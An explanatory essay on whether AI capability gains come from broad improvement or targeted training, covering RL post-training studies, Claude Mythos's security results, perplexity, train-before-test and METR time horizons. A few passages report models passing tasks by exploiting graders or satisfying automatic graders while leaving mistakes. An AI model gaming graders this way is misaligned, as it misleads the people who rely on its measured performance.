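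Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments but classify it as improvement of a method the model already had, so part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain the right answer given an astronomical number of attempts, so their measure, pass@k, is informative only for a practical number of attempts.

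There is also more direct evidence that training can widen a model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training procedure that first samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on problems near or beyond that edge, and reinforcement learning makes the new methods reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

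This result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, since the new methods again came from a teacher. It also narrows the disagreement. A small model that practises on its own attempts at ordinary problems mostly becomes more reliable at things it could already do, but its range of abilities can grow when training adds outside guidance or exercises that combine skills.

A commercial developer can combine all of these and train for much longer. One coding model that Yue and colleagues examined had trained for 832 steps. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes runs of thousands of steps, in which the model also learned to use outside tools. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. Their result is good evidence about RLVR in early 2025, but it doesn't establish a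 limit on what post-training can do in 2026.

### How far the gains spread

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks progress is more piecemeal than most people realise. In the letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he describes how a lab improves a model at one programming language, or at a niche of healthcare or finance. Researchers find or generate a large amount of data for that field, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser takes even more work, because they build many training environments, each for a narrow set of tasks. Ng accepts that models generalise to a limited degree, and expects this piecemeal work to keep progress rapid.

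Controlled experiments mostly support the view that transfer is limited. In the clock-arithmetic study, the forward-only model improved on the type of problem that suited its method and made essentially no progress on the other type, even though both used the same operations. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, trained models on pairs of skills, then tested them on problems that needed both at once. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost every case they failed to combine the two. Accuracy stayed close to zero in most settings on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy.

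Transfer seems to work better in the opposite direction. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills might not be enough to learn the combined tasks. For example, a model working as an office assistant may need to search a database, use the result to choose a date and then update a calendar. Training on each action separately doesn't teach the model to pass the right information from one to the next.

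How broadly a model improves therefore depends partly on how the developer designs the training exercises. Training on a thousand exercises that each involve a single call to a calendar may make the model excellent at using a calendar and little else. Exercises that each cover a whole job are harder to build and check, but they give the model practice in planning and error correction, which other jobs also need.

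Training on one task need not damage a model's other abilities. The how-to models showed no systematic declines on 12 standard tests of other abilities, and a few scores improved. A rise of more than 10 points on the trained task with little change elsewhere is a targeted gain. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models had simply memorised the web pages behind the test. Even when they deliberately put test material into the training data on a large scale, a 7-billion-weight model gained only 3 points. Better base models also gave better results after reinforcement learning, so the targeted gain depended on earlier training too.

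When a new model improves in every field, it is therefore hard to tell why. Its developer may have found something that raises general ability, or may have built practice environments for 20 fields at once. Outsiders rarely know which fields a model has practised, so if it is suddenly good at 3D modelling, they can only suspect that it practised it. Giving every model the same practice before testing can help separate the two explanations.

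### The cybersecurity skill of Claude Mythos

The strongest case of an unintended jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic therefore gave it at first only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that "we did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* restated this more strongly, claiming that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all.

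Anthropic's wording does not rule out that Mythos practised repairing faulty programs, including ones with security holes, without anyone setting out to teach it to attack them. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. By that account, its skill at exploiting flaws was a side effect of training in a closely related field. This is much weaker evidence that practice in programming would improve, say, legal advice.

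Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser that had already been fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Mythos also discovered previously unknown flaws, which is better evidence of general skill because it could not have memorised them.

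The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside tester, also found a large improvement. It built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how Mythos would do against a well-protected company.

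AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved during development) of the same model. It finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. The model's name had not changed, so a customer comparing names would have missed the improvement.

AISI also compared the model with the earlier trend to judge whether this was a step change. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of security task that models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure well how far above the trend they were, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos completed all six every time.

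Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a known flaw, and Epoch concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in that ability.

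The evidence on whether Mythos was better at finding flaws was mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

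In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security systems, reported that small, cheap models had recovered much of the same analysis when tested on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replied that the small models had received the relevant code, a description of what to look for and hints.

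This is a serious weakness in Fort's comparison, since knowing where to look in a large program is much of the work. Still, the result suggests that earlier models had part of the skill but needed help to use it. Mythos could search for a flaw, recognise it and in many cases build an attack without that help. As with the 20-step task, a model that can do the whole task alone may differ from its predecessors mainly in how reliably it does each part.

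Several independent sources provide good evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws. The only evidence that the jump was untargeted is Anthropic's own statement, which outsiders cannot check without knowing what the model practised on. Other scores don't settle whether it was targeted. Anthropic reported that Mythos made large gains over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, which suggests a broad improvement. But as Marcus pointed out, Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's general index, and its seven-month lead over the trend in security was much larger. The difference could come from a general cause, if security work depends unusually heavily on coding and autonomy, or from extra practice on security-related problems.

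### Measuring a model before post-training

Testing the base model before post-training begins is one way to find out where a gain arose. OpenAI made this partly possible in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a series of measurements going back to GPT-3.5.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not trained on. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The measure uses only the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over n tokens,

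log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its log-perplexity would be 1.04 and its perplexity 2.8. It would be about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower is better.

OpenAI takes its main measurements on its internal computer code. The table converts the published figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each base model assigned to the correct token. Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same data with OpenAI's permission, and the table includes that model.

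| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later stages draw them out. GPT-4, for example, could already make productive use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop that ability deliberately and eventually build reasoning models. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, that model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year.

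In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in the full series, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Base models began improving again with GPT-5.3.

The one clear step in Epoch's general index, at o1 in December 2024, came during this flat period. OpenAI's base models were barely getting better at prediction, yet its released models jumped more than a year ahead of the old trend. This is strong evidence that post-training, along with the extra computation reasoning models use for each answer, can produce a step change. It doesn't show that the underlying abilities were new, because the same pattern would appear if a base model's rare successes became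 dependable.

Base models improved quickly in 2026, so it is harder to tell what caused the latest gains. OpenAI attributes the fall in perplexity mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI's help with the work. Post-training also continued throughout, so the timing alone can't prove that better prediction caused the mathematical results. Zvi also notes that two measures will tend to move together when everything is improving at once.

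The flat period might also be partly an illusion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and Zvi notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 10% longer, a model that predicted each character exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 1.00 instead of 0.91, so a better model could appear not to have improved. The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the graph's shape was a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the amount of test text is small.

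Equal falls in perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability either. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can get below a certain score, and nobody knows what that score is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, and an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

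Comparisons between companies are even harder, because most use different test texts and tokenizers. Anthropic had not published any perplexity figures when Zvi wrote. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of its security skill Mythos already had at the end of pretraining.

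## Testing whether a gain is limited to the trained tasks

A language model's test score can rise because its training data contained the questions and their answers, which researchers call leakage or contamination. It can also rise because the model was trained on similar questions, or because its abilities improved more broadly.

Leaked answers make a score meaningless, because a model can repeat an answer without being able to solve the problem. Practice is a legitimate way to teach a skill, and it may make a model really better at the task, but it also makes the model hard to compare with one that hasn't practised.

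Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare training on the test task to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

Developers can give a model this kind of practice without aiming to raise a particular score. From late 2023, their technical reports began to mention changes to pretraining that could do this. Qwen's developers added examples of instructions and responses to the pretraining text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of the text they used to look more like questions and answers. Gemma's and Llama 3's developers tested different mixtures of text to see which gave the best benchmark results.

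*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, pretrained models on the highest-ranked pages, and removed text that overlapped with the test questions. The models needed about half as much computing power to reach the same scores as models trained on data chosen by a strong existing method, but they lost some broader ability. Models trained on data matched to 39 other benchmarks remained competitive on the original ten. Targeting a wide enough range of tasks can therefore produce something close to a broad gain.

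### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed compensating for unknown differences in practice by giving every model plenty of practice before the test. In this procedure, now known as train-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on the same examples, which are of the same kind as the test questions, and then scores them all. If one model's lead disappears, practice could have explained it, but if the lead remains, the model has some other advantage.

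They tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, and GSM8K, the school mathematics questions mentioned earlier. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because the technical reports began to describe the new practices around then. Moving the date by a few months didn't change the findings.

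Newer models have often had more pretraining, so a simple average would mix the effect of practice with the effect of computing power. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute C as 6 × its number of weights × its number of training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here A is accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% when there are four options. The constant c is the log of the compute at which models begin to do better than guessing, and α is how quickly they improve above that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

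Before the extra training, θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards, θ was small on both tests and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had caught up, though many had started at the level of random guessing.

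To check that practice could create such a lead, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then gave both further practice, the difference disappeared again.

They also found a way to separate practice from leaked answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead under the usual scoring method, which takes the answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the researchers presented the same questions with four lettered options, as in MMLU, a large lead appeared. Leaked answers would not explain why the lead depended on the format. The newer models' lead on MMLU itself disappeared when the lettered options were removed, so it came mostly from being better at multiple choice and not necessarily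 from greater knowledge.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 examples can teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of the questions. The result shows that such training could have produced the newer models' 19-point lead, but not that the lead was superficial.

Equal practice also made some apparent jumps more gradual. Older models pretrained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations did little better than guessing on MMLU, and accuracy rose sharply above that level. After the models had practised on 64,000 examples, accuracy began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before this practice and 95% after it. Changing the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested for emergent abilities, did not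 remove the jump on MMLU. Part of the apparent jump in knowledge came from models without much practice learning to handle multiple-choice questions.

The newer models could still be better overall. The comparison holds pretraining compute constant, and more compute still raised scores. It also leaves out running costs. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion, for similar pretraining compute, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. But the researchers estimated that giving the models equal practice shrank the apparent progress per unit of compute since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size.

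Their findings also held for 36 models that already had some post-training, but did not cover the long runs of reinforcement learning that developers began to use in late 2024.

### Practice with one worked answer

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the idea to models that other researchers had post-trained to reason. They first showed that the original procedure's results depend on the practice material. They trained the same small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% between collections.

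Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model attempts that question repeatedly, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. This mainly teaches it what kind of response the test requires. In the second stage, the model practises on the test questions without the answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and training rewards the most common final answer.

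Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts give the answer 60, 10 give 45, and the rest give various other answers. Training rewards the 14 because 60 is the most common answer. If 60 is correct, the model's success rate on that question might rise from 44% to nearly 100%. If 45 is correct, the rate might fall from 31% to nearly 0%. The method can therefore help only if the model's most common answer is usually right.

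Wang and Heckel tested whether practising on test questions gives models an unfair advantage by letting them practise on half of MATH500 and scoring them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

The main comparison was between a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights and versions of it that had been through further training for reasoning. In published results, the trained versions were ahead by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through both stages of practice, the difference almost vanished, and the base model even beat several of the trained versions. A Llama model with 3 billion weights showed the same pattern on MATH500:

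| | Published score | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Version trained with reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Lead of the trained version | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

A model whose score rises from 0.6% to 40.5% with one worked answer clearly had much of the ability already. The trained version's score fell, however, which is unexpected after more practice. The published scores come from the papers that introduced the models, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves, so different test conditions may account for some of the change.

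DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, was an exception. It kept its lead after all the models had practised, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may be artefacts of task familiarity, the part of a score that comes from having practised that kind of task. This conclusion may be too strong, because rewarding the most common answer also makes a model more consistent. A user who asks a question once benefits from consistency, whether it comes from the developer's training or an evaluator's. The experiment does show that the base models could reach nearly the same scores without anyone supplying more than one answer.

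The method can also reveal ability that an ordinary test misses. On a set of hospital cases where the model must name the diagnosis, one small medical model rose from 69% to 86%, and two Qwen models reached about the level of human doctors. The single worked answer was essential. When the researchers skipped it for another Qwen model, the model's most common answer became "appendicitis", which it eventually gave in 99.93% of its responses.

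Equal practice is feasible for small models. In one trial, an ordinary test took 19 minutes, Wang and Heckel's procedure took about two hours, and the original version took about ten hours. But their evidence comes from small open models and mostly from mathematics. Majority voting also doesn't work well for programming, since agreement among a model's attempts is a poor guide to whether the code is correct. The method therefore can't settle the argument over coding agents.

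### Testing closed models

Both procedures require access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. Outsiders can still vary the tasks they test these models on.

An evaluator can write new tasks after a model's release. The model can't have seen the answers in training, although an agent with internet access may find them if someone posts them. But the model may have trained on similar tasks. For example, training a model on thousands of bug repairs also prepares it to fix new bugs.

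Private tasks have the same limitation and are harder to keep secure, because testing a hosted model means sending the tasks to whoever runs it. When METR tests an open model through a hosting company, it uses only one that will not retain the data. Tasks may also be unknown to the public but available to the model's developer, which can train on its own research problems.

An evaluator can help show what a model has learned by altering familiar tasks, such as by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem, renaming everything in a program or removing the options from a multiple-choice question. If the new model loses its lead over the old one on the altered tasks, it had probably memorised the originals or become used to their layout. The evaluator should give both models the altered tasks, because a change can make a task harder for every model.

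The most direct way to test whether a gain comes from practice is to use control tasks, which developers have little reason to train for, such as following the rules of an invented card game or cataloguing objects under an unfamiliar scheme. Epoch AI's results on WeirdML, where progress did not speed up, are a rough example. Good controls are scarce because tasks important enough to measure are often worth training on too. A task may also stop being a control once a test of it becomes popular and developers start reporting their scores.

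### Subtracting the gain on control tasks

To use controls, score the old and new models on both the suspected tasks and the control tasks, under the same conditions, and subtract:

targeted part = gain on suspected tasks − gain on control tasks

Suppose users report that a new model is much better at programming. An evaluator takes a published set of coding tasks, writes new ones of the same kind and difficulty after the release, and adds a set of controls. These results are invented:

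| Task set | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published coding tasks | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| New coding tasks | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Control tasks | 50% | 56% | 6 points |

The gain on the published tasks exceeds the gain on the controls by 18 points. Of those, 4 may be due to leaked answers, because the model did 4 points better on the published tasks than on the new coding tasks. The other 14 are a gain in coding that did not extend to the controls. The remaining 6 points of the gain on the published tasks appeared on every set and are the best estimate of the broad gain.

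With 100 tasks in each set and one attempt at each, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about −1 to 37, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 tasks in each set, the interval runs from about 8 to 28. The 4 points for leakage would be too small to distinguish from chance with either number of tasks. These figures assume that all results are independent. Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

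The controls should also start from a similar score. If the old model had scored 90% on them and the new one 96%, the gain would again be 6 points, but the odds of success would have multiplied by about 2.7. That is the same factor as on the published coding tasks, where the score rose from 40% to 64%. The 18-point difference between the two gains would then reflect their different starting scores and would not be evidence of targeting.

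Subtraction also assumes that, without targeted training, both scores would have risen by the same amount. But a general improvement in checking for mistakes might help more with a long programming task than with cataloguing, much as better coding and autonomy may have given Claude Mythos its skill in security. Past releases can be used to partly check this assumption. If coding scores have usually risen 10 points more than the controls, only 8 of the 18 points are unusual. Subtraction could also underestimate the effect of targeted training if the developer trained on something close to the controls.

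### Could developers have targeted METR's tasks?

METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for this kind of test. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores and that investors followed METR's chart closely.

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out in December 2025 that a developer could raise its score without having the actual tasks. Most of the tasks that take people between a minute and 16 hours come from a collection called HCAST, and METR's paper on it describes what each task is about. At the task lengths that mattered most for leading models in 2025, the tasks were mainly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work. A developer could order similar training tasks from a supplier. It could also raise its score without trying to, since developers want their coding models to have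 these skills anyway.

The same post suggests that the opposite may have happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed every task lasting two to four hours. There were only six such tasks, mostly security contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training the model on security because those skills could be misused. If so, that decision noticeably lowered the estimate of the model's general software skill.

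A separate complaint is that models may have seen the answers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks that Witkin could match to METR's original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public problems without public solutions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* confirms that METR records this distinction for each task. Leakage could distort the trend as well as individual scores, because published answers have had more time to enter newer models' training data.

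A problem can be public without its answer having leaked, though. In the suite METR used in early 2026, 34 of the 228 tasks had public solutions. In March, METR recalculated the time horizons without those tasks. Most models' estimates changed by only 5 to 10%, and some went up. This is strong evidence that leaked answers did not produce the long-run trend.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop is about three-quarters of a doubling, or two months of progress at the rate METR was then estimating. Nearly all of the drop came from a few long AI research tasks in RE-Bench, a set whose solutions are all public. On one of these tasks, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%.

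Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that involve optimising a program, which is what RE-Bench mostly requires. METR therefore suspects the difference shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. This evidence makes leakage less likely, but the model may still have had a lot of practice at optimisation. Removing the public tasks can't test for that, because the private tasks cover similar kinds of work.

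METR largely accepts this point. One of the main researchers behind the measure wrote for METR (2026) that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into a training environment. METR would have to build more realistic environments than the companies do to make gradable tasks that don't overstate performance in real work, which is hard. The researcher still defended the long-run rate of improvement, which is based on years of models and on tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000.

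METR has also measured time horizons outside its main suite. They varied widely between fields, and those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. But METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, which would be surprising if companies had trained only for the tasks in its main suite. This is weaker evidence against targeted training in general, because companies also train models for mathematics and computer use.

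Adding tasks makes the measure harder to distort. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and removed or revised others, some of which models could easily pass by exploiting the grader. In November, Kinniment and colleagues went further by adding longer tasks and tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Judgement tasks could become good controls once METR has given them to several generations of models.

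Another comparison uses records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would imply almost a fourfold increase, but these figures alone can neither confirm that nor rule it out.

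Naam writes that, at an 80% success rate, the length of OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. One would expect this growing gap if practice had helped more with tidy, gradable tasks than with ordinary work. It could also arise because real work is messier in ways unrelated to training, or because staff gave the agents harder jobs as the agents improved.

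Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The evidence suggests that improvement in software and research work is real and rapid, and that leaked answers account for only a small part of the measured gains. There is much less support for treating METR's chart as a measure of general AI ability.

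### When a targeted gain is enough

Whether a gain is limited to the trained tasks may not matter to someone who uses the model for one of those tasks. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invoices and it now processes 90% of an accountant's invoices correctly, up from 60%, the accountant has a better tool, even if the model is no better at chess or contract law.

That is enough to decide whether to use the model for that job, provided the test resembles the job. A test whose answers leaked into the training data doesn't meet this condition, because the model won't have seen the answers for new invoices. Gains from familiarity with a test's layout may not carry over either. Getting better at choosing between four lettered options is of little use to someone whose questions don't come with options. A gain also doesn't count for this purpose if the model has learned to satisfy an automatic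 grader while leaving mistakes that a person would have to correct.

An organisation that can train models itself also has to decide which model to train. For example, a hospital might be choosing between an expensive model that already does well on its records and a cheaper one that does badly. Testing them as they are shows which would be more useful today, but the hospital would need to test them after the same amount of training on the task to see which is better to train. The cheaper model may then do just as well.

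A targeted gain is also poor evidence of how a model will do at other work. The accountant can infer little from its work on invoices about how it would handle a tax dispute, or even invoices under new rules that differ greatly from the ones it practised. Similarly, a jump in programming doesn't mean that lawyers or managers are about to see one.

The difference between a broad gain and targeted gains in many fields at once matters for forecasting, even when the two look the same to customers. If the gain is broad, the model should also improve in fields where nobody has built training tasks. If it is a collection of targeted gains, each new field will need its own data, environments and graders, and progress will be slowest where those are hard to make.

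## Why a gradual gain can be felt as a sudden one

A model can improve steadily and still seem to jump at one release. This is partly because errors compound over long tasks, as in the earlier 20-step example.

### Small errors in long jobs

Take a job of 50 steps that an agent completes only if every step succeeds. If it gets each step right with probability p, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, then

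chance of finishing = p⁵⁰

When the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it finishes the whole job 22% of the time. At 99%, it finishes 61% of the time. The error rate per step has fallen by two-thirds, and the agent finishes nearly three times as often, but a test of single steps would show a gain of two points, which looks like a routine update.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

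number of steps = ln s ÷ ln p

A model that is 97% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 23-step job. At 99% reliability, the job can be 69 steps long, and at 99.5% it can be 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can do, so time horizons can keep doubling while the gains in reliability per step shrink.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents do repair some. If an agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors, the error rate that matters is (1 − p)(1 − r), and the result changes a lot:

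| Share of errors repaired | Finishes at 97% per step | Finishes at 99% per step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 61% | 39 points |
| Half | 47% | 78% | 31 points |
| Nine-tenths | 86% | 95% | 9 points |

An agent that already recovers well from its mistakes gains much less from making fewer of them. An agent that learned to fix two of every three mistakes would raise its success rate from 22% to 61%, even if it made just as many mistakes as before. A harness that runs tests and shows the agent what failed could have that effect without any change to the model.

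Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to look up words each turn and keep a running total. The best model in one experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, was almost perfect on the first turn but was right less than half the time after 15. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later on. This happened with larger models too, but mostly not with models trained to reason before answering. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Fixing a weakness like this can increase the length of the tasks a model can complete far more than its accuracy on a single step would suggest.

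Researchers still dispute whether agents doing realistic work follow the simple formula. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, and the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), however, had found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds.

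*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's curve can't establish that the risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape even if the risk within each task were constant. Repeated attempts at the same tasks gave no sign of a falling risk. For five leading models in METR's older data, they suggested that the risk rises, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with those data. The 50-step calculation is therefore better treated as an illustration of how errors compound than as a forecast for a particular agent.

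### When handing over a job saves time

Let H be the time a person needs to do a job by hand, c the time needed to instruct the agent and check its work, and p the agent's chance of success. If the agent fails, the person does the job by hand after all. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p)H on average, so

time saved = H − [c + (1 − p)H] = pH − c

Delegating a job to a model saves time on average when the model's success rate, p, is greater than c/H, where c is the time it takes to instruct the model and check its work, and H is the time the job takes by hand. For a job with c = 24 minutes and H = 60 minutes, the threshold is 40%. At a success rate of 22%, delegating wastes an average of 11 minutes per job, while at 61% it saves 12.

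The next table follows the same job through four imaginary releases, each of which halves the error rate per step.

| Release | Errors per step | Finishes the job | Time saved by delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | −21 minutes |
| B | 3% | 22% | −11 minutes |
| C | 1.5% | 47% | 4 minutes |
| D | 0.75% | 69% | 17 minutes |

The model improves by the same proportion with each release, but a sensible user does the job by hand until release C and then starts delegating it. Someone who tried release A, gave up and came back for release D would find that the agent, which had almost never finished the job, now usually did.

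The time saved also grows gradually, from just above zero once the agent passes the threshold. But the amount of work people hand over changes abruptly, especially if many of their jobs have similar thresholds. They may then reorganise their work around the agent. Willison, for example, had always resolved at New Year to take on fewer new projects, but with coding agents available, resolved to take on as many as possible in 2026.

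The threshold differs from person to person. If a user's checks miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes ten hours to fix, the threshold for the same 60-minute job rises from 40% to 68%. This user would still lose 9 minutes per job after an improvement from 22% to 61%, so a large measured gain makes no difference to how they work.

Published models of delegation have a similar structure. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), an agent is worth using instead of a chat assistant if its reliability exceeds the assistant's by at least the ratio of the extra time and trouble it causes to the loss from a failure. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the worker also chooses how carefully to check the AI's work, and the worker and the employer can lose different amounts from a failure. A worker might therefore find an agent worthwhile when the employer, who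 bears the loss from missed mistakes, does not.

### Have agents become more dependable?

An agent with a 60% success rate might complete the same 60 jobs out of 100 every time, or have a 60% chance at each of them. The average is the same, but a user can learn which jobs to hand over only if the agent succeeds at the same ones each time. Researchers have to run each job several times to tell the two cases apart.

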